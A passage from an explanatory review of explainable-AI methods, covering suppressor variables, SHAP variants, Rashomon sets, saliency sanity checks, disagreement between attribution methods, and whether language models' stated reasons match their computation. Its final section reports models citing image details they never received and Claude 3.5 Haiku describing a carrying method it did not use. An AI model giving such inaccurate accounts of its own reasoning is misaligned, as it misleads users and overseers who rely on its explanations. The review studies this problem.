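Readable models have the same problem. Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to GAMs and to models with only a few non-zero weights. A reader can see the −0.71 in the noisy example but can't tell from that number alone whether the feature carries information about the outcome or only corrects another feature.

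A common test of faithfulness is to remove a feature and see whether the model gets worse. Removing *X*₂ cuts accuracy from 97% to 87%, so an explanation that highlights *X*₂ passes. This result is correct, because the model does rely on *X*₂. Haufe and colleagues count it against the test, but the mistake comes when a reader assumes that any feature the model relies on must be related to the disease.

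### Describing the model or describing the world

Defenders of attribution can reply that it was only meant to describe the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) take this view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where they treat the numbers entered into an algorithm as causes of its output and leave aside what causes what outside the computer. On this view, the attribution of +3 to *X*₂ is correct.

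Haufe and colleagues answer that people want explanations for more than this. Doctors want to check a model against medical knowledge, scientists want to find new associations, and some users want to know what to change to get a better outcome. Suppressors can mislead all of them. If a hiring model gives weight to sex, for example, it may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing a difference between the sexes from some other measurement. An auditor can't tell which from the weight. The two sides disagree mainly about what the scores are useful for.

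The statistical association property is also too strict in some cases. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that some features matter only in combination, and use the product of two features as an example. If each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, neither alone gives any information about the product, but together they determine it. (Martin and Haufe use 0 and 1, but with those values each feature is informative by itself.) A method that scored only features individually associated with the outcome would miss both.

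Their own remedy relies on knowledge of causes. They imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Before the test, the patient has a 15% chance of diabetes. A reading of 130 raises that chance to about 97% if the breakfast had 30 grams of carbohydrate but lowers it to 0.2% if it had 90 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading.

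Ordinary Shapley values therefore give high carbohydrate intake a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe instead calculate the importance of carbohydrate intake as though someone had set the glucose level by hand. A level set by hand doesn't depend on what the patient ate or whether the patient is ill, so carbohydrate intake scores zero.

This zero describes diabetes, but it would be false as a description of a model that makes good use of the breakfast information. The method also needs a diagram of what causes what, which experts often have to supply. An explanation that relies on their diagram can't serve as an independent check on the beliefs they put into it.

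*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the activation pattern to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, approximates the model around one input with a simple linear model, then converts the linear model's weights to reduce the influence of suppressors. PatternLocal outperformed other methods on a benchmark built for this problem.

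### Filling in the missing features

A SHAP score depends on the model's expected output when only some features are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. The marginal version draws them from the whole population, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match the known values. If a patient's height is known but their weight is not, the marginal version draws weights from people of all heights, and the conditional version draws them only from people of that height.

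Janzing and colleagues show the difference with two yes-or-no features that always agree, each equally often 0 and 1. The model outputs the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above the average:

- Marginal SHAP gives the first feature ½ and the second 0.
- Conditional SHAP gives each of them ¼, because learning the second feature reveals the first.

Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal version because it assigns zero attribution to a feature that the model ignores. But it also tests the model on impossible cases, such as one in which these two features disagree. Lundberg and Lee originally proposed the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute.

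Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values should depend on the purpose. They trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. An applicant who wants a different prediction from this model needs to know which features it uses.

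Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then trained a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they shared credit with correlated genes that the model had dropped. Marginal scores achieved a similar benefit with a different linear model, which itself spreads weight across correlated genes.

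Neither version solves the suppressor problem. Suppose that *Y* and *X*₂ in the simplest example follow normal distributions with equal variance. Someone who knows only that *X*₁ is −2 would then expect an output of −1, and someone who knows only *X*₂ would expect 0. The scores are:

| | *X*₁ | *X*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| Conditional | ½ × (−1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0 | ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − (−1)) = +1 | 1 |

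The conditional version gives all the credit to the feature that is unrelated to *Y*.

### How a coefficient changes sign

Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model on American health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist size. Higher blood pressure and a larger waist both lowered the predicted risk. Chen and colleagues don't discuss why, but correlated features can produce this result even when each feature alone has the expected effect.

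Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, give the formula for a linear model with two features, all measured in standard deviations. The coefficient of the second feature is

$$\beta_2=\frac{r_{Y2}-r_{Y1}\,r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

where *r*_Y1 and *r*_Y2 are the features' correlations with the outcome and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If all three are positive and the second feature is the weaker predictor, its coefficient turns negative once *r*₁₂ exceeds *r*_Y2/*r*_Y1. With correlations of 0.44 and 0.10 with the outcome, that happens above 0.23. If the features have a correlation of 0.60, the coefficients are 0.59 and −0.26.

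Medical researchers have argued over a reversal of this kind for years. Some studies link low birth weight to high blood pressure in adulthood, but many find the link only after adjusting for current body size. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, simulated 1,000 men with realistic correlations: 0.11 between birth weight and blood pressure, 0.50 between current weight and blood pressure, and 0.52 between the two weights. The share with high blood pressure was:

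| Current weight | Lower birth weight | Higher birth weight |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 27.2% | 36.2% |
| 90 kg or less | 23.1% | 19.9% |
| Over 90 kg | 56.9% | 55.0% |

Men who had been heavier babies had high blood pressure more often than men who had been lighter babies, but slightly less often when compared within the same adult weight group. Their overall rate was higher because 46% of them weighed over 90 kilograms as adults, compared with 12% of the lighter babies. In a linear model with both birth weight and adult weight, the calculated coefficient for birth weight is about −0.21.

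Both results are correct, but one compares all men and the other compares men of similar current weight. Which comparison is more useful depends on what causes what. If heavier babies become heavier adults and the extra weight raises their blood pressure, adjusting for current weight removes part of the effect of birth weight. Tu and colleagues note that the same data fit more than one causal account, so an expert has to choose between them on other grounds.

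Shapley values can reverse in the same way. In a simulated diabetes example, Martin and Haufe found that a high body mass index got a negative score once the features also included blood glucose and long-term blood sugar, although people with a higher index had diabetes more often. Plotting the outcome against one feature at a time shows this kind of reversal but would not show treatment confounding, which distorts the recorded outcomes.

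### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Each example so far has had one best model, but in practice many different models may predict about equally well. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30 for a linear model, and many of the resulting models typically have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrates this with three equations that have almost no features in common. Neural networks behave similarly. Breiman trained a small one 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and reached 32 distinct solutions that had about the same test error but each gave a different picture of the data.

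Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that an analyst can't determine from a dataset which model generated it. A faithful explanation of one good model is therefore weak evidence about nature and weak evidence against an expert who disagrees with it.

A researcher can instead ask how much any good model has to rely on a feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start with a reference model and collect all models of a chosen type whose expected error is at most ε higher. They call this collection the Rashomon set. For each model *f* in it, they measure reliance on a feature as

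$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{expected error after scrambling the feature}}{\text{expected error before}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error. The lowest and highest values in the set form a range. If a clinician complains that a model ignores an important risk factor and the range for that factor begins at 1, at least one good model does not rely on it. If the range begins well above 1, every good model of that type relies on it.

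Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. They could not inspect the program, so they studied models that predicted its scores, and concluded that race, sex and their stand-ins were probably not the main factors. The conclusion assumes that at least one of their accurate models relied on these features as much as COMPAS did.

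The range can't identify suppressors, though, because every good model can rely on a feature that has no association with the outcome. In the noisy example, every linear model that comes close to 97% accuracy needs *X*₂, so the range for *X*₂ would begin above 1.

More recent work finds the same multiplicity in larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical accuracy can give opposite signs to the score of the same feature, and that no known test predicts when this will happen. It therefore treats even a perfectly faithful explanation as an account of one arbitrary model among many. In genetics, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) takes it as established that equally accurate models disagree about which genes matter, and examines how the training settings researchers try affect which genes they report.

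Two models can make the same decision about the same case while their attributions differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures this difference by comparing attributions between pairs of models, but cautions that low agreement doesn't prove the models work by different mechanisms.

If several models predict equally well, a hospital could reasonably choose the one whose explanation its doctors accept. The doctors' agreement with the explanation would then be no evidence that the doctors are right, because the hospital used that agreement to choose the model.

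Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proposes collecting a set of explanations instead of relying on one. Li simulated credit scores from a known formula with four independent features, trained five kinds of model, and compared each model's average SHAP scores with the true values. The number of credit inquiries had the largest true value, 37.5, and the models' scores for it ranged from 35.6 to 41.8. All five models ranked the top two features correctly, but two swapped the bottom two. This modest disagreement probably reflects small errors in fitting the formula, since a model can't substitute one independent feature for another.

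Li's system has language models write explanations, use them to make predictions, and revise them when the predictions are poor. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o predicted simulated credit scores with a typical error of 5.97 points with no explanation, 3.36 with an explanation that had 10% noise, and 0.81 with the true explanation.

Li calls an explanation faithful when it matches the true relationships in the data, so these results don't show whether an explanation describes how a particular model reached its output. Li distinguishes four things an explanation can be about: the model, the observed data, the population they came from, and the causes at work. A claim about each needs stronger support than a claim about the one before, and Li's system produces no claims about causes. Selecting explanations because they improve predictions won't remove suppressors, since the most useful explanation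 in the diabetes example would have to mention breakfast.

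## When is the explanation method at fault?

Sometimes an explanation method gives a misleading score, and the expert then disputes something the model never did. A suppressor variable is a different problem, because it can make a correct score look wrong. Suppose a model adds one point of risk for each degree of fever above 37 °C but stops adding at 39 °C. For a patient at 40 °C, fever accounts for two points. Some methods score features by the gradient, which is the change in output for a small change in the input. Such a method gives temperature a score of zero, because going from 40 °C to 40.1 °C changes nothing. A doctor who reads this score as fever's contribution will complain that the model ignores a high temperature. Integrated Gradients, with 37 °C as its reference, gives the correct score of two.

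The problem is easy to see in a formula this short, but for an image classifier with millions of weights, nobody knows the correct explanation, so the method's output can't be checked against it. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that a method should pass if its output depends on the model at all.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two such tests. The first destroys what a network has learned:

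1. Make a saliency map of an image with the trained network. One of their images was a photograph of a junco, a small bird.
2. Replace the weights in the layers nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Continue towards the input, one block of layers at a time, until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each map with the original, by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

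If the map still looks the same at the end, it can't be describing anything the network learned.

The second test shuffles the training labels. The researchers trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example. If someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and the explanation stayed the same, it would explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

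| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output for a small change in the pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image | Map changed |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | No change with random weights; still plausible with shuffled labels |
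| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | No change with random weights |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a reference | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained |

Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and involves no training and no model to explain.

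The last row is harder to judge. With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar to the original if they ignored the signs of the scores, but with signs included, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the map shows the shape of the digit.

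Expected Gradients, the method used in the COVID-19 X-ray study, includes a similar multiplication. A white printed letter could therefore stand out in its maps partly because it is white, which makes the maps weaker evidence than the marker swaps.

A method that fails the test may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that the results depend on the images and the task. The paper used images constructed to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. When a photograph contains a single bird, a map has little else to highlight, so trained and random networks can produce similar maps. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method works, since a map can change when the weights change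 and still be wrong about both networks.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 1,000 unrelated locations at a 5% significance threshold will produce about 50 false positives.

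*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Feature attribution, linear probes and several methods that intervene on a network's internal parts have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper adds a small demonstration with BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found internal values that correlated with whether the review was favourable. A probe also predicted the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy.

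Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations but not the probe's success. The researchers therefore propose comparing every explanation with explanations of randomised networks. They calculate a measure of how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, for the trained network and for *n* random copies. As in the marker-swap experiment, the *p*-value is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *r* is now the number of copies that do at least as well as the trained network. Twenty copies are enough for a *p*-value below 0.05 if none does as well as the trained network, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

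Comparing the trained models with 100 random copies changed the interpretation of some familiar results. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, were significantly better only in the middle layers. The researchers also probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the locations of places. Its initial representations of the place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, with a clear difference by the end of the network.

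The trained BERT does contain information about sentiment. But a word like "awful" already carries that information in the input, and even layers with random weights pass much of it on, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network computed the sentiment.

The paper calls this test a low bar because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. In its simplest example, a network copies an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two internal parts, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Switching off *B* does not change the output, so a researcher could report that *A* produces it. Another could switch off *A* and report the same of *B*. An expert who expected *B* would reject the first report and accept the second, although the evidence for both is equal. A further experiment shows that both parts matter. Setting *A* to 1 while *X* is 0 changes the output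 to 1, which an explanation based on *B* alone cannot predict.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiment will distinguish between the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of picking one. It exempts exploratory work meant only to generate hypotheses.

### When methods disagree about one model

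When two methods explain the same prediction differently, it does not necessarily mean that one of them is wrong. Neely and colleagues had already shown that popular methods rank features differently when Krishna, Han and colleagues made the first systematic study of the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but not about the exact scores.

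Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six explanation methods on four datasets. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the features in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. On records of criminal defendants, which had only seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the image pieces being scored. SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.90 when scoring patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when scoring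 single pixels.

Much of this disagreement may not be an error. Suppose a model adds 3 points of risk for each previous stroke and 0.1 for each year of age. The patient is 70 and has had one stroke, while the average patient is 65 and has had 0.2 strokes.

| Method | Stroke | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 7 |
| SHAP | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Every score is correct, but gradient × input ranks age first because it compares the patient with someone aged zero. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative only if they calculate the same quantity from the same starting point. A method that ranks features differently on repeated runs with the same settings is at fault.

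LIME's scores for the same case can change between runs because it alters its copies of the case at random. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's did. A change in scores points to the explanation method only if the model stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data, in which the SHAP ranking of two closely related measurements, perimeter and area, reversed 48% of the time, even though each ranking was faithful to its own model.

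Other measurements from 2026 of how well SHAP and LIME agree range from close agreement to almost none. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, a study of electrical signals from around the eyes, reports correlations between the two methods of 0.72 to 0.83 for three models that combine many decision trees, but 0.24 for a single tree. The simplest model had the most disagreement, although Krishna and colleagues had suggested that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the two methods shared between one and four of their top five features. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a study of credit risk, they shared eight of their top ten, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

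Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) reported the lowest agreement between methods in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*. They compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles each feature. In their introduction, they give the highest correlation between methods as about 0.11, but their results table lists 0.24 for SHAP and LIME, 0.15 for LIME and permutation importance, and −0.46 for SHAP and permutation importance. With only 12 features, none of these correlations differs significantly from zero.

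Depending on the method, a doctor would see high blood pressure ranked first (SHAP), eighth (LIME) or twelfth (permutation importance). Kishore and Navaneethan suggest that shuffling it did little harm to the model's performance because the model could recover the information from related features, while SHAP gave it credit for its effect in combination with them. Both results could be faithful to the model. Kishore and Navaneethan present their correlation as the first quantitative evidence in diabetes prediction that the methods measure different things, but Neely and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues had measured such disagreement between methods years earlier.

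Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed a second group of participants pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When SHAP was one of two explanations that disagreed, they chose it two-thirds of the time.

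### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Since methods disagree, researchers often check them against specialists. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven saliency methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined it again, so that the researchers could compare the maps' errors with ordinary disagreement between specialists. They used two measures:

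- Overlap: the area that both outlines cover, divided by the area that either covers
- Hit rate: how often the highest-scoring point of the map falls inside the radiologists' outline

GradCAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its average overlap was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. Its overlap was higher than theirs for two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. It did badly on support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected these with an AUC of 0.969, but GradCAM's highest-scoring point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

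The mismatch may have arisen because GradCAM drew a poor map of a network that did use the device. Or the map may be right, and the network used another part of the image, perhaps something that tends to appear in X-rays of patients who have such devices. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which.

Their other results don't settle which reading is right. GradCAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. This fits the first reading, because GradCAM works from a layer with much lower resolution than the image. But its maps were also better when the network was more confident, which fits the second, because a network that has found the lesion should be more confident. A network may also be able to recognise a tube from a short stretch of it, whereas a radiologist outlines the whole tube.

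Newer work has found much closer matches on other tasks. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, GradCAM's average overlap with radiologists' outlines of lung tumours was 0.72, compared with 0.163 for the support devices.

### Why agreement with experts does not validate a method

A close match with expert knowledge also doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Da Silva, 2026) measured agreement with experts and faithfulness separately, using networks that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. GradCAM++, a refinement of GradCAM, matched pathologists' outlines best, with an overlap of 0.52 for the most accurate network, compared with 0.46 for SHAP. To test faithfulness, Da Silva replaced the pixels each method scored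 highest, step by step, with the image's average colour and recorded how far the predicted probability of cancer fell. The average fall was 0.61 for SHAP and 0.57 for GradCAM++, so SHAP was more faithful by this measure.

The two rankings differ only slightly. The paper also reports no statistically significant difference in overlap between GradCAM++ and SHAP, although its confidence intervals are far apart.

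The methods in this study agreed fairly well, and da Silva proposes that pathologists place more confidence in areas that at least two methods highlight. That would help if the methods made unrelated mistakes. Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, but both methods multiply by the pixel's value and can trace an object that a network with random weights has never learned to recognise.

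Experts can likewise agree with a map for reasons unrelated to the model. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) recorded where radiologists looked on chest X-rays. The radiologists' gaze had an average correlation of 0.63 with each other's, and the best saliency maps reached 0.44. But radiologists tend to look at the same central areas of any chest X-ray. When the researchers corrected for this habit, the correlation between radiologists fell to 0.03. A fixed map of where radiologists typically look, made without any model, would therefore have scored well before the correction.

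Clinical studies often report that experts approve of the explanations. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 GradCAM maps of correctly classified images at 4.39 out of 5 on average. But a map that traced the lungs regardless of how the classifier made its decision might also have earned a high rating.

Choosing an explanation method by its agreement with experts can hide a fault in the model. Suppose a classifier relies on the diseased area in 70 of 100 X-rays and on a printed marker in the other 30. One method always highlights the diseased area, regardless of what the classifier used, and another highlights what the classifier used. Radiologists would agree with the first method on all 100 images and with the second on only 70. A hospital that chose the first method for this reason would never see the marker highlighted.

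## Do the reasons language models state match how they reach answers?

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary prose, without a separate method such as a heat map. The same network produces the reasons and the answer, but that does not guarantee that the reasons describe how it reached the answer.

A language model may give a right answer but state reasons that specialists find wrong. It may also state reasons that match the textbook and satisfy specialists but don't describe how it reached its answer.

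### Right answers with wrong reasons

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, they gave it 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s picture quiz for doctors. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, then graded each part of the model's output using the official explanation as a reference.

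GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory, a difference that could be due to chance, and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 35.5% of the model's correct answers came with an explanation that had at least one flawed part. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

These figures depend on who did the grading. In the main analysis, one physician graded each question. When a second physician graded the 34 internal medicine cases, the two agreed only moderately about the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, so those who scored lower may have missed some.

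When a model gives a correct answer with a flawed description, it may have reasoned from the description and been right by luck, or it may have picked the answer on other grounds and written a description to match. Researchers can't tell which happened from the physicians' grades, but they can by testing the model without the image.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 questions from the same journal, all of which clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the pictures and 37.7% without them. Guessing would give 20%. The researchers also read models' explanations and found correct answers supported by details of images the model had never received.

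Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small language model that could not process images on questions from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the test, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of the X-rays that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Its answers can only have come from the wording of the questions and patterns in the test, so the radiological reasons it gave did not describe how it chose them.

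A model that invents findings when the image is missing may still use the image when it has one. GPT-5 scored almost 29 percentage points higher with the images, so they affected many of its answers. But models sometimes seem to invent findings even when they have an image. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), models sometimes gave the same answer after the researchers swapped the image, and justified it with contradictory descriptions of the two images.

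### How specialists grade newer models

Specialists often approve of models' explanations when no image is involved. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (2024), two physicians graded OpenAI's o1-preview on R-IDEA, a 10-point scale that covers the case summary, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation and the alternatives considered. The model got a perfect score 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 for senior physicians and 16 for trainees.

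Later models have also done well. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, three senior orthopaedic specialists rated the two models' reasons for their conclusions about low back pain, without knowing which model had written them. Average ratings ranged from 3.88 to 4.88 out of 5. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a pilot study of physiotherapy for back pain, the median ratings for three reasoning models were "competent" or "proficient".

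A model's reasoning can score highly even when its diagnosis is wrong. Educators developed R-IDEA for doctors' notes, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that in practice it measures how well someone has written down their reasoning. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in which the models had to request each test result. The best model reached 68% overall accuracy. Yet among the 17 models whose full reasoning the researchers could read, 91% of R-IDEA scores met the threshold for high-quality reasoning.

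The models often stopped requesting information too soon. In the last of three rounds, they obtained only 26% of what was available and often lacked the genetic results that determine the exact diagnosis and treatment. A model can write a coherent argument from the results it has and still be wrong because of one it never requested.

Braitsch and colleagues describe the reasoning scores as unrelated to accuracy in their abstract, but their results show a correlation of 0.56 across models, meaning that models that wrote better reasoning tended to be more accurate. A language model graded the reasoning, and the researchers checked its grading against one experienced haematologist, so this study is weaker evidence about expert opinion than the studies with human graders.

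A study of legal reasoning had similar results. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. They asked it to write a legal assessment of each case and predict whether the court had found a violation. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared its assessments of 22 cases with the court's reasoning.

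Without guidance, the assessments scored an average of 3.95 out of 5 for thoroughness. When the prompt set out the court's four-step test, the average rose to 4.45, but the number of correct predictions fell from 18 to 17. Someone who always answered "violation" would also have got 17 right. The correlation between thoroughness and a correct prediction was 0.08, but this is weak evidence because nearly all the marks were high and the students who gave them agreed on exact scores hardly more often than chance.

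One assessment, in a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey, is more revealing than the averages. The model wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the restriction unlawful. That finding would have been enough to establish a violation, but the model did not draw this conclusion and went on to the remaining steps. This part of the argument seems to have had little influence on its prediction.

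Readers can also overrate a model's reasoning at first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models wrote judgments for a Polish legal qualifying examination. The jury at first thought the judgments looked legally valid, but on closer reading found disjointed reasoning and legal provisions applied to irrelevant points.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

Reading an explanation more closely doesn't help when the stated reasons are correct but the model reached its answer another way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a simple example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, where they work. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Asked how, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

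Inside the network, the researchers found two calculations running in parallel:

- An estimate of the size: a number near 36 plus a number near 60 makes about 92.
- The last digit: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The stated method is partly faithful, since the network does look up 6 + 9 in something like a memorised table, but the researchers found no carried 1. They traced the same calculations in the conversation and in the bare sum, so the model had not switched methods.

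A network's units are hard to read because each one responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million components. Few are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as "ends in 6". The researchers then drew a graph of how the active components affect each other and the answer. The substitute only approximates the original model, so the graph is a hypothesis that they had to test on the original.

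Researchers tested this by suppressing groups of the model's components while it added 36 and 59. When they suppressed the group for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last place. Suppressing the group for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, although adding 6 to itself would suggest 92, so the effects are not exact.

The answer 98 does not rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1 and the textbook method would give 98 as well. Stronger evidence against carrying is that the estimate of about 92 stayed mostly intact when the researchers disrupted the last-digit calculation, since someone who carries can't finish the tens without the ones. Substituting digits that don't carry, such as 1 and 2, would be a sharper test, because the textbook method would then give 83 and the parallel calculations would give 93.

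Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used the same lookup when the text contained no explicit sum. The model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and it predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the component for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The graph doesn't explain why the network combined these particular digits, because it takes as given how the network moves information from one word to another. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes addition in a language model differently, as several small sums of remainders computed in parallel.

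The researchers traced how the model produced the answer 95, but not how it produced the sentence about carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

A model's stated reasons can also match how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, headache and pain under the ribs, and had it choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Components representing preeclampsia were active in the network before the word had appeared anywhere. When the researchers suppressed them, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder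 or bile duct problem.

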